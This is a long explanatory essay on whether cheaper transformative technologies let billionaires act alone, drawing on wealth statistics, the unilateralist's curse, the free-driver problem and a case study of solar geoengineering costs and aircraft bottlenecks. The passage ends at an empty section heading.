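# Wealthy individuals acting alone as transformative technologies get cheaper

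## What it means for one rich person to act alone

In July 2012, a small company released about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the Pacific off Haida Gwaii, a group of islands on Canada's west coast, without any government's approval. It wanted to make plankton bloom, hoping to bring back salmon and sell carbon credits.

That was a unilateral act, meaning a project that affects many others and that one actor begins on its own judgment, without their agreement. For most of the twentieth century, few actors other than governments could pay for a project big enough to change an ocean or a climate. A private person can now afford some of these projects. The political scientist David Victor named this worry in 2008, using "Greenfinger" for a rich individual who alters the climate as its self-appointed protector. People now have similar worries about rockets, engineered organisms and artificial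 intelligence (AI). The two main questions are whether cheaper technology makes unilateral acts more likely and what stops them.

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a decision, such as smoke from a factory, an externality. A unilateral act is one whose externalities are large and widely spread. Someone who acts alone may mean well and turn out to be right, but the act is still unilateral if the people who live with the result had no say in it.

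### Where the law stands

A unilateral act can be licensed, tolerated, unregulated or prohibited. It is licensed if a government has formally approved it, for instance with a permit or a launch licence (such approval is also called state sanction). It is tolerated if officials know about it and have some power to stop it but leave it alone. It is unregulated if no rule covers it, and prohibited if a rule forbids it, even if nobody enforces that rule.

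A ministry can tolerate a project by staying silent without approving it, and its officials can still use existing powers to stop it. An unregulated project is safer for the person behind it because a legislature must first write a rule, which can take years. If a project is prohibited, stopping it depends on whether the government finds out in time and whether the penalty is large enough to deter someone very rich, since a fine of $1 million is 0.01% of a $10 billion fortune.

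Even a fully licensed project can be unilateral from a foreigner's point of view, because the licence comes from one government, which rarely represents people in other countries.

The same act can also be prohibited in one place and unregulated in another, depending on which state has jurisdiction, or legal authority over a place, person or activity. States have jurisdiction over their own territory, over companies incorporated there and, to a varying degree, over what their citizens do abroad. No state owns the high seas, so authority over a ship there belongs mainly to its flag state, the country where it is registered. Since owners can often choose where to register a ship, they can to some extent choose which law applies to it. Someone deciding where to put a laboratory or data centre has a similar choice.

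International agreements close this gap only in part. As a rule, a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. Decisions by a treaty's members may be binding, creating a legal duty, or non-binding, recording what governments recommend or hope for. Both kinds mostly address governments, and they usually affect a private person only once a government has written them into its own law. So the world's governments can agree that nobody should do something while a person planning to do it breaks no law that a court could apply.

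### Builders, owners, funders and users

A wealthy person can take part in a project in four ways, and a regulator has to look in a different place to find out about each.

Building a technology means directing the work, including hiring people, buying equipment and finding a site. Builders leave physical traces and usually face a bottleneck. A bottleneck is something other than money that a project needs and others can withhold, such as aircraft, launch sites, chips or skilled staff. Its suppliers know something about the project, and a regulator can question them or order them not to sell.

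Owning the organisation that builds the technology leaves a trail of documents instead, which is clearest when the organisation sells shares to the public. When the rocket company SpaceX filed to do so in 2026, it disclosed that its founder, Elon Musk, held 85.1% of the votes (Morningstar, *SpaceX's IPO filing*). After the sale he held about 82% (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk can't sell a single SpaceX share for a year*). Some of Musk's shares carry ten votes each, so he can decide what the company does even though other people own much of it. A private company in a secretive jurisdiction may disclose none of this.

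Funding others is the hardest of the three so far to trace. Banks see the transfers, but the officials who oversee rockets or pesticides generally do not, and a donor can route money through a foundation or an investment fund. Legal duties also tend to fall on whoever does the work, so a funder can back a project that would not exist without them and need no permit for any part of it.

How much a regulator can see of a finished product's use depends on how the maker supplies it. Companies that build frontier AI models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time, commonly run them on computers they control and give customers access over the internet. This creates an account, a payment and a log of requests. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. When someone runs one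 on their own machine, the developer has no log to give the regulator.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A large amount of it requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is one of the few signs of a powerful model that outsiders might detect before the model exists. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Agents can do some of the work of skilled staff, which matters to someone acting alone because skilled staff are a bottleneck and can refuse to work on a project or report it.

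The roles overlap in practice. SpaceX develops its own AI models and builds the data centres that run them, while Oracle, the company Larry Ellison co-founded, sells computing power to others (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang drops from world's top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off*, 2026). Musk is both an owner and, as SpaceX's chief executive, a builder. Ellison's advantage is different, because he owns a large stake in a bottleneck that other people's projects depend on.

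### The size of private fortunes

Forbes (2026) counted 3,428 billionaires in its annual list, published in March, with $20.1 trillion between them, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier. Twenty of them had more than $100 billion each. According to Hoey (2026), in *Here are the world's richest people in 2026*, those twenty had a combined $3.8 trillion, and nobody had more than $100 billion in 2017.

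These totals are of little use for working out who could pay for a particular project. The number of people who have at least a given amount is more useful, and we can estimate it roughly from the Forbes rankings that Scripps News published.

| Fortune of at least | People, roughly |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3,428 |
| $2 billion | 2,050 |
| $8.8 billion | 400 |
| $22.7 billion | 110 |
| $37.5 billion | 56 |
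| $69.3 billion | 26 |
| $108 billion | 19 |
| $148 billion | 10 |

The number of people who could carry out a given project if they chose to is the number of capable actors, or N. The table sets a ceiling on N for expensive projects, and probably too high a one, because hardly anyone will stake everything they own. Suppose a person will spend at most a tenth of their fortune. Then a project costing $10.8 billion is open to about 19 people and one costing $880 million to about 400. The assumption of a tenth is arbitrary, but some discount of this kind seems right. (For projects that cost only a few million dollars the table is no help, since far more people than these could pay.)

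On 3 December, the Swiss bank UBS (2026) published a newer count of 3,302 billionaires with $19.7 trillion. The total differs slightly from Forbes's because the two counts are separate. In UBS's own series, the number of billionaires grew 13% over the year and their wealth nearly 25%. UBS also tried to identify the people most inclined towards ambitious projects, and found 440 "moonshot billionaires" who put significant money and time into ventures with very uncertain and possibly transformative results. They hold $5.6 trillion, and AI accounts for nearly 40% of it. Nearly three-quarters of the billionaires UBS surveyed plan to put more into such ventures over the next 15 years, though the survey covered only 111 people, all of them the bank's clients. Most of this is presumably ordinary investment in companies that obey the law, so 440 is not an estimate of the number of potential Greenfingers.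 Still, the findings suggest that wealth and an appetite for very uncertain ventures often go together.

No other fortune is comparable to Musk's. On 12 June 2026 SpaceX first sold shares to the public in its initial public offering (IPO), and Musk became the first person worth more than $1 trillion, "at least on paper", according to CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*. Estimates of his wealth fell from $1.32 trillion on 16 June to $957 billion eight days later and a low of $683.6 billion at the start of August, then rose to $1.04 trillion in early October (Burleigh, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, 2026). Technology shares fell again in the autumn. On 5 November alone Musk lost $79.7 billion, and the 500 richest people together lost $185 billion, according to The Straits Times. By 1 December Forbes estimated his fortune at $890 billion (InternetUA,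 *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд*, 2026), and two days later Bloomberg's index put it just above $900 billion (NEWSru.co.il, *BBI*, 2026).

### Why a trillion dollars on paper is not a trillion to spend

Forbes and Bloomberg value a stake in a listed company by multiplying the latest share price by the number of shares the person holds, so a person can lose $80 billion in a day without buying or selling anything. Most of Musk's wealth in June was a single stake in SpaceX, worth about $866 billion according to The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire* (2026). Gerut reports that SpaceX had sold only 4% to 5% of its shares in the offering. The price buyers paid for those shares set the value of all the others, and nobody knows what buyers would pay if the rest came up for sale. An analyst quoted by Gerut said that releasing all the restricted shares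 at once "could be catastrophic to the share price".

Musk cannot sell the shares, the largest part of the world's largest fortune, until June 2027 anyway. Founders usually promise not to sell for 180 days after an offering, but he promised not to sell for 366 days, with no early release. Selling would also mean paying tax on the gain and eventually giving up votes. MoneyLion's *Elon Musk Says Most of His Wealth Isn't 'Cash'* reports that Musk said cash makes up less than 0.1% of his net worth. At Forbes's March valuation of $839 billion, that is at most about $840 million.

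Very rich people commonly get round this by borrowing. They pledge their shares as collateral and spend the loan, which gives them cash without a sale and so without a taxable gain (Fortune, 2026). But companies can limit such borrowing. In April 2023 Tesla, Musk's car company, capped loans to its directors and executives against its shares at $3.5 billion or 25% of the shares' value, whichever was lower (Caproasia, 2023). Musk's Tesla shares were worth about $76 billion that week, so he could borrow less than 5% of their value. Someone who controls several companies may also be able to borrow from one of them. In October 2022, the month he bought Twitter for $44 billion, Musk borrowed $1 billion from SpaceX against part of his stake in it and repaid the money a month later. According to Fortune (2023), most robust boards would disapprove of such a loan.

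Shares can sometimes be used in place of cash. Days after its offering, SpaceX used an option to buy Cursor, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers, and paid $60 billion in its own stock. An owner can also direct money that belongs to the company, including the roughly $86 billion that SpaceX raised from the public. A person's fortune can therefore understate the resources they control. But directors owe legal duties to the other shareholders, who can sue, and a listed company has to publish accounts.

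The more a project costs, the more all this constrains a person. Someone with Musk's fortune could pay for a $100 million project in cash without needing to tell any lender, share buyer or board member. A $50 billion project would take months of selling, borrowing or persuading, and someone else could refuse at each step.

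## How falling costs raise the chance that someone acts

When a project gets cheaper, more people can afford it, and the chance rises that at least one of them will start it. Rough estimates of that number and that chance depend heavily on the assumptions, especially for the chance, but they show how a harmful project that probably nobody would start at $10 billion could become very likely at $100 million.

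### From a lower cost to more capable actors

Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, which means that the number of people who have at least a given amount shrinks by about the same factor each time that amount goes up tenfold. If N₀ people have at least w₀ dollars, the number with at least w dollars is

N(w) = N₀ × (w/w₀)^(−a)

The exponent a sets how quickly the number of people falls as wealth rises. When a is higher, there are fewer people at the very top relative to the level below, so a fall in cost adds proportionally more people who can afford to act.

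Forbes counts 3,428 people with more than $1 billion and 20 with more than $100 billion. The number of people falls 171-fold as the fortune rises 100-fold, so the exponent a is about 1.12. A tenfold fall in the fortune a project requires therefore multiplies N, the number of people who have that much, by about 13. N rises from 20 people at $100 billion to about 262 at $10 billion and 3,428 at $1 billion. If nobody spends more than a tenth of their fortune, these are the numbers of people who could pay for projects costing $10 billion, $1 billion and $100 million, respectively. These estimates are calculated from the two Forbes counts, and Forbes has not published any such estimate.

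The figure of 262 comes from the formula, so it needs checking against actual counts. *Billionaire Census 2026* (Imberg and Shaban, 2026), a report by the wealth-data company Altrata, gives 278 people above $10 billion in 2025. That is close, although Altrata's list of 3,795 billionaires is longer than Forbes's and their combined wealth of $15.1 trillion is smaller. Forbes's rankings fit less well. About 400 people on its list have at least $8.8 billion, where the formula gives about 300, and interpolating between the ranks suggests that roughly 340 have at least $10 billion. On the Forbes figures, the first tenfold fall in cost multiplies N by about 17 and the second by about 10, so the factor of 13 is only an average.

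Published exponents are mostly higher than 1.12. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916–2019* (Lee, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual figure for wealth as around 1.5, but its own analysis of US tax data suggests 1.2 if income from capital is proportional to wealth. In *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026), the exponent for Norway's 400 richest people averages about 1.3 between 2011 and 2025. A tenfold fall in cost multiplies N by 16 if a is 1.2, by 20 if it is 1.3 and by 32 if it is 1.5, so a factor of 13 is on the cautious side.

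Wealth at the top may not follow a power law. Brzezinski (2013), in *Do wealth distributions follow power laws?*, tested 57 data sets from magazine rich lists and found that a power law was consistent with only about 35% of them. Even in those cases, other curves fitted about as well. Teulings and Toussaint (2025), in *Top Wealth Is Distributed Weibull, Not Pareto*, rejected the power law for every region and year in which Forbes's list had enough billionaires to test, although the average they report for the world's billionaires between 2001 and 2021 implies an exponent of 1.12, the same as the simple calculation. They prefer a Weibull distribution, in which the numbers shrink faster and faster towards the top, as they do in Forbes's 2026 rankings. A fall in cost therefore multiplies N most when only the very richest could afford the project to begin with. The factor of 13 summarizes the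 range between $1 billion and $100 billion and shouldn't be applied far outside it.

The formula clearly gives too few people at wealth thresholds below $1 billion. At $30 million, it predicts about 170,000 people, but Imberg and Shaban estimate about 557,000. Under the one-tenth rule, each of them could afford a $3 million project.

Growing fortunes can also raise N, even if a project's cost stays the same. The number of people with more than $100 billion rose from 15 to 20 in a year, according to Outlook Business' *From Elon Musk to Mukesh Ambani* (2026). Altrata's count of people with more than $10 billion rose from 192 in 2021 to 278 in 2025, which raised N about as much as a 28% fall in cost would have.

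These figures include everyone who could pay, whether or not they would want to. They also don't account for bottlenecks, so they overstate N for any project that faces one.

### From more capable actors to a mistaken act

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg worked out what happens when many people can each start the same project. They imagine twenty countries that can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphur particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and cools the planet by almost a degree. No country is selfish or unusually foolish, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic of twenty honest guesses, which is usually too high.

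They named this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. If several bidders each estimate what an oil field is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay, even if the average estimate is right.

Their model has N people who all want what is best for everyone. The project has a true value, V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*. Each person instead has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and starts the project if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and are as likely to be too high as too low. Write F(x) for the chance that one person's error is below x. Faced with a harmful project, a person correctly holds back if their error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which has probability F(−V*). All N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that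 at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The calculations below assume that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and give V* in standard deviations of those errors. A V* of −1 describes a project whose harm is about as large as a typical person's misjudgement of it. One person would start such a project by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of four people would start it is about 50%, as Bostrom and colleagues report. This chance rises towards certainty as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it.

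The physicist Joseph Rotblat is one of their real examples. In 1939 he realised that a uranium chain reaction could make a bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. By their account, he set off Britain's bomb project when he confided in colleagues after war broke out, fearing that Germany was working on a bomb. Other scientists had made similar findings, so the secret depended on all of them keeping quiet. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

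Combining this formula with the wealth figures gives the chance that someone starts a harmful project as its cost falls from $10 billion to $1 billion and then to $100 million.

| True value of the project | N = 20 | N = 262 | N = 3,428 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* = −2 | 37% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| V* = −3 | 3% | 30% | 99% |

In the second row, each person has only about one chance in 740 of misjudging the project badly enough to start it. With 20 people that is a small risk, and with 3,428 it is close to a certainty. (Using 340 people instead of 262 in the middle column raises the 30% to 37%.)

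V* measures harm relative to how hard the harm is to judge, so a terrible project can have a V* near zero if experts disagree about it, and a moderately bad one can have a V* of −5 if the damage is obvious. At −5, the chance that even one of 3,428 capable actors would go ahead is only about one in a thousand. The curse is therefore mainly a problem for projects whose effects are seriously disputed.

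Good projects also become more likely as the number of capable actors grows. One person would wrongly pass up a project with a V* of +1 about 16% of the time, whereas four people would all pass it up less than once in a thousand. But with 20 capable actors, someone is already almost certain to start even a barely worthwhile project. Going from 20 to 3,428 adds almost no good projects, so nearly all the extra projects in the model are harmful.

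### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that errors are independent has the biggest effect. Very rich people who consider the same project will probably read the same studies and may hire the same experts, so if one of them is too optimistic, the others are likely to be as well. Suppose half the variance in each person's error is common to everyone, which is a correlation of 0.5. At a V* of −2, the chance of a mistaken act is then about 20% for 20 people, 50% for 262 and 76% for 3,428. At −3 it is about 2%, 10% and 26%. The risk still rises with the number of people, but it is no longer nearly certain in any of these cases. A note in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), the earlier version of the paper by Bostrom and his co-authors, says that including non-independent information would make the model far more complex. Nobody knows the right correlation for billionaires, which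 is a good reason not to take the 99% figure literally.

Most capable people will also have no interest in any particular project. If one in 20 would ever consider it, the three values of N become 1, 13 and 171, and the chance of a mistaken act at a V* of −3 is about 0.1%, 2% and 21%. A small risk is roughly proportional to N, so each tenfold fall in cost still multiplies it by about 13, provided the interested share stays the same as less wealthy people become able to afford the project. That share could well change, because someone with $1 billion may be less willing to spend a tenth of it on a strange venture than someone with $100 billion.

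The actors in the model are altruists, but real ones often aren't. Bostrom and colleagues note that a selfish person may go ahead with something they correctly judge to be good for them but bad for everyone else, or may overestimate what they themselves will gain. Neither requires a mistake about the common good. If each of N people independently has probability q of wanting to go ahead for any reason, including greed or spite, the chance that at least one does is still 1 − (1 − q)^N. Selfish motives raise q and so add to the danger.

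Errors may also be biased in one direction. If people are generally too optimistic about such projects, a bad one may well go ahead even when only one person is able to start it, and the curse makes this worse. People who became rich by backing unlikely ventures are plausibly more optimistic than average about the next one. General pessimism would lower the risk, but the risk would still grow with N as long as some large errors remained possible.

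The curse is milder for acts that someone can undo. If a project goes badly and others can stop it, the losses are limited to the harm done before then and the resources spent stopping it. But the harm may go unnoticed for a while, and people who disagree may spend a lot of resources repeatedly doing and undoing the same act.

The reverse problem arises when any one of several actors can block a project. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so if four people each hold a veto, they will block a good project with a V* of +1 about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues' main example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto most decisions. A government that requires separate approval from each of many agencies would be protected against reckless projects but would also lose good ones. The owner of a bottleneck can also block a project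 by refusing to sell.

### The free driver

The unilateralist's curse requires someone to be wrong, but the economist Martin Weitzman described a separate problem that would remain even if everyone judged perfectly. The familiar problem with climate change is the free rider, who benefits from other people's emission cuts without paying for any. The opposite problem is the free driver, who supplies too much of something that affects everyone because it is cheap to do so. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, pointed out that spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere creates this problem, because it is so cheap that one state that felt endangered could do it alone.

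If cooling the planet costs almost nothing, the actor who wants the most cooling sets the level for everybody. For example, if three countries would be best off with no cooling, half a degree and one degree, the third will cool the planet by one degree. The other two then get more cooling than is best for them and may have no cheap way to reverse it. All three already know exactly what suits them, so more research wouldn't change what any of them does.

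A larger N makes it more likely that at least one capable actor has an extreme preference, just as it makes an extreme error more likely. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which was the cause, because someone who has misjudged the common good would buy the same equipment as someone who simply prefers a cooler planet.

Sharing evidence can correct an error, but it does nothing about a conflict of interest, which needs a binding rule or some kind of bargain. Weitzman proposed a supermajority vote, in which more than a simple majority must approve before anyone acts. His model is based on the idea that acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act can have very different consequences. In a 2012 working-paper version, he reported that the rule reaches the best outcome for the group as a whole in his model. He called the analysis "only partial" and thought that geoengineering without proper governance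 could lead to outright conflict between countries. Like other international agreements, a vote among governments would usually bind a private person only through national law.

### Holding back on purpose

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for well-meaning people who could act alone. Under this principle, such people should become less willing to start or block a project alone, by enough that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to do this.

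The simplest remedy is shared deliberation. The people who could act pool their data and reasoning before anyone decides, and if this brings them to the same estimate, no outlier is left to go ahead. But people may still disagree once they all have the same facts, and in some cases, such as a recipe for a dangerous virus, sharing the information is itself the harmful act. They may also not know who else is in a position to act. Several thousand private individuals can't find one another as easily as twenty governments can, particularly if some of them are keeping their plans secret.

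A person can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by allowing for the chance that they are the most optimistic of the group. Careful bidders at auctions ask what the item is probably worth given that every other bidder thought it was worth less, and bid below their first estimate. Someone considering a unilateral act can similarly ask how good the project would be if everyone else who could start it had looked at it and declined.

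Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this implies in a simple case. Project values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each person's error also has a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. For four people and a V* of −1, this stricter threshold cuts the chance of a mistaken act from about 50% to about 9%. However, all four would also pass up a project with a V* of +1 about 6% of the time, compared with almost never under the zero threshold.

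When the information is cruder, a person may have to act only some of the time. In an example from the 2013 version, each person sees a green light if the project seems good and a red one if it seems bad, and the green light is right 75% of the time. If several people can act, going ahead on green with some probability below one gives better results than always going ahead, and that probability should fall as the group grows.

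All these calculations require an estimate of N, which a private person may have no good way to make. They also assume that everyone adopts the rule. If one of the four people ignores it and acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of a mistaken act in the same example rises from 9% to about 21%. The rule works best among people who already agree to follow it, and they may not be the ones who pose the risk.

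The third way is to defer to the group in action while continuing to think for oneself, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". In their model, almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic person removes the bias. Even letting the tallest person decide would work, although it gives no protection if that person has bad judgement, and people are unlikely to accept it. More realistic options are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if a vote is impossible, to imagine how one would go. In their five-person example, an actual majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value in advance.

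Scientists have occasionally agreed to pause research until they could discuss its safety. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists did this for research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for restarting the work.

Deferring to the law is a weaker safeguard where there is no international law, because each country decides for itself and the one that thinks best of a project is the most likely to allow it. The unilateralist's curse then operates between countries instead of between people. This is especially relevant to rich people, who may be able to move a project to the most permissive country.

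It is also unclear whose votes should count. A vote among those able to act leaves out people who decided early on that the project was a bad idea and never acquired the means to carry it out, so the remaining voters are likely to be too favourable. It also leaves out everyone else who would live with the result, which seems very hard to defend for projects that only billionaires can afford. Even if a vote among 262 rich people prevented the single most optimistic estimate from determining the outcome, they would still be deciding for everyone else.

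### The case for people who act alone

One objection to the principle is that many people who went against the majority turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following the principle throughout history would have led to better results. Their hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. The 2013 version also discusses Galileo, who on a simple reading of the principle should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

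*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, goes much further. It adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. The post argues that many things already hold people back, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things, and that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons, it argues that people already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem.

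This is a persuasive warning against applying the principle to everything, but most of the examples are unlike a project that changes an ocean or a climate. Galileo and Semmelweis (who argued that doctors should wash their hands) made claims that other people could test and reject. Schindler and Tubman rescued people who wanted to be rescued, against the wishes of their persecutors, so the two sides were hardly making honest judgments about the same common good. Petrov prevented something instead of starting it. Ellsberg is closer, because nobody can take back a leak. In his case, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote should include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the Pentagon Papers published. Thomas Austin, the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, is a better historical comparison for a wealthy person altering an ecosystem.

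The post's claim about weapons also holds only when the danger is obvious, which is when V* is far below zero and the curse has little effect. With a new technology, well-informed people may honestly disagree about whether it is dangerous.

One commenter on the post makes a different criticism, that a majority can be much less informative than it looks. If 90% of people take their opinion from the same authority, their agreement amounts to one opinion, and a few dissenters who reached the same conclusion independently may be better evidence. This is the problem of correlated errors again, but here it is a reason against deference. The commenter recommends "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is very close to the slogan about complying in action.

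Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, accepts the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but doubts that it describes how projects usually go. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he observes that most cities could probably afford to put sulphur into the stratosphere, yet it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Existing institutions protect against many individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising drug should generally pass it on for testing even if it may have side effects, because later stages exist to find them. Similarly, society benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless. He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with disasters that are unlikely but extremely damaging, activities that governments regulate poorly, and new technologies.

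Armstrong's argument gives strong reason to think that N alone overstates the danger. Someone who could pay for a project may still need permits, or may fear losing customers or being arrested. His argument is much less reassuring about an expensive new technology that no law covers, because that falls into at least two of his three areas. His example of a city is also fairly comforting, because a mayor answers to voters, a council and a national government, whereas a private person spending their own money may answer to none of these.

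How far the principle should apply to the very rich depends partly on why acting alone has often worked out well. In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues gave two possible explanations. It may have been luck, in which case people should still adopt the principle now. Or people may have been too deferential, so the curse helped by offsetting their deference. If they are still too deferential, removing the curse without also reducing deference could make things worse. The second explanation is plausible for a junior scientist or a civil servant, who can lose a job by defying colleagues. It is less plausible for someone with $10 billion, who can usually replace colleagues who disagree.

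## Solar geoengineering and what money alone does not buy

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. Its leading form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would use aircraft or balloons to put reflective particles, usually sulphur compounds, into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above most clouds and rain. There, sulphur dioxide turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter a small fraction of incoming sunlight back to space. Rain soon washes such droplets out of the lower atmosphere, but they last much longer in the stratosphere, where strong winds spread them around the world, according to SRM360, a website about solar geoengineering.

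Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economics paper. The cooling faded as the droplets fell out of the air, so lasting cooling requires replacing them continually. The method also leaves carbon dioxide in the air, so if a large programme suddenly stopped, the warming it had been offsetting would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

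Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, put the cost of unchecked climate change at trillions of dollars a year and the direct cost of a modest injection programme at a few billion. This gap creates the free-driver problem between countries and is also the basis for Victor's Greenfinger. In *On the Regulation of Geo-engineering* (2008), Victor argued that the world would soon need norms for geoengineering and doubted that treaties could establish them.

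### What the cooling would cost

The usual starting point is a 2018 estimate by Wake Smith, a former aviation executive who lectures at Yale, and the economist Gernot Wagner. They designed a fleet of new high-altitude aircraft and estimated that its first 15 years would cost just over $30 billion, or $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year on average, according to Harvard SEAS's *Calculating solar geoengineering's technical costs*. The programme would start small and aim to halve the rate of warming. By its fifteenth year, the planet would be only about 0.3°C cooler than without it. A programme large enough to cool the planet by 1°C would cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

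Reynolds and Wagner put the cost of delivering a kilogram of sulphur dioxide at about $1.40 by purpose-built aircraft and about $5 by small balloon. Putting a million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere every year would take two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it. Aircraft could deliver that for about $2.8 billion a year and balloons for about $10 billion. Each balloon carries 5 to 10 kg, so this would take 200 to 400 million balloons a year, or 6 to 13 launches every second. On Reynolds and Wagner's figures, the result would be about 0.2°C of cooling.

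The balloon estimate is probably too low. It is based on the $25 to $50 that hobbyists pay for a balloon, but a commercial balloon company's figure from about the same time was roughly $40 per kilogram, which would bring the yearly cost to $80 billion.

In 2019 Reynolds and Wagner called deployment by a single private actor unrealistic, partly because $30 billion was expensive compared with a billionaire's personal wealth. That reason is much weaker now that the largest fortunes have grown so much. About 26 people have at least $69.3 billion, and each could pay $2.25 billion a year with a little over 3% of that sum. Someone willing to spend only a tenth of their fortune over 15 years would need about $340 billion, which rules out nearly everyone but Elon Musk. Paying over 15 years is still easier than paying at once, because the rest of the fortune can keep growing.

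Cooling the planet by 1°C would cost $20 billion a year. Even someone with $900 billion would have to raise more than 2% of that sum each year for decades, probably by selling shares or borrowing against them. The founder would also have to arrange for the programme to continue after their death, or persuade someone else to take it over.

### Why aircraft are a bottleneck

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, accept that the wealthiest individuals could perhaps afford a large programme. They ask a harder question, which is who could carry one out without substantial help and against strong opposition. (The Smith here is the same Wake Smith.)

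Their test is 1°C of cooling by 2050, compared with a world without injection. That is about 0.5°C per decade, more than twice as fast as the planet is now warming. They think such a rapid programme would be unwise, but chose it because some influential commentators have considered something similar.

The first obstacle is the aircraft. A programme of this size would inject one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year, using from just under a hundred to several hundred planes. They would have to carry heavy loads to the lower stratosphere over the tropics and subtropics, with engines that keep burning in very thin air, and no existing plane can do this. Only a few established manufacturers, such as Boeing, Airbus and Embraer, could design and build one, and about as few could supply the engines. From this, Horton and colleagues conclude that ten states are technically capable: the United States,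 France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. The planes would also need secure airbases at low latitudes in both hemispheres, which six of the ten already have.

Aerospace companies depend on their governments for money, contracts and political support, and governments treat them as strategic assets. Horton and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that a manufacturer would develop the aircraft for a private buyer without at least tacit support from its government. They therefore see little scope for a Greenfinger, even one who deals only with privately owned companies.

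The remaining obstacle is other countries. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China have enough economic, diplomatic and military power to go ahead over strong objections. If India tried while both opposed it, for example, China could cut off the ingredients that India's drug industry imports. They think it is impossible to say in advance whether either superpower could stop the other.

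Horton and colleagues support this with three Cold War cases. Both superpowers wanted scientific research in Antarctica, and it went ahead. Both came to oppose atmospheric nuclear tests, which eventually ended. They disagreed over Project West Ford, an American plan to put a belt of tiny copper needles in orbit, and the United States launched it despite a Soviet threat to destroy it. Three cases are thin evidence, and Horton and colleagues call their conclusions provisional. The nuclear case also suggests that superpower opposition can work slowly. The test ban treaty dates from 1963, but France announced its switch to underground testing only in 1974, and China switched only in 1980.

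For a private person, the point about aerospace companies matters much more than the theory about superpowers. A billionaire needs runways, engines and permission to fly, so one uncooperative government may be enough to stop the project. The project couldn't realistically be kept secret, because the fleet that Smith and Wagner designed would make about 4,000 flights in its first year and about 60,000 in its fifteenth.

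However, the argument assumes that governments object. A government that wanted the cooling but preferred not to be responsible for the programme could let a rich person pay for it, and the aircraft bottleneck would then hardly matter. Horton and colleagues note that neither the United States nor China had an official position on solar geoengineering, but they don't analyse in detail what would happen if neither strongly supported or opposed it.

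Experts seem divided on lone actors. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reports one researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature. But a HeraldNet column cites a New Scientist poll in which more than half of researchers thought a "rogue actor" would drive deployment. The poll's rogue actors include countries and companies as well as billionaires, so it is weak evidence of how likely a billionaire is to act alone.

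### Cheaper planes and smaller programmes

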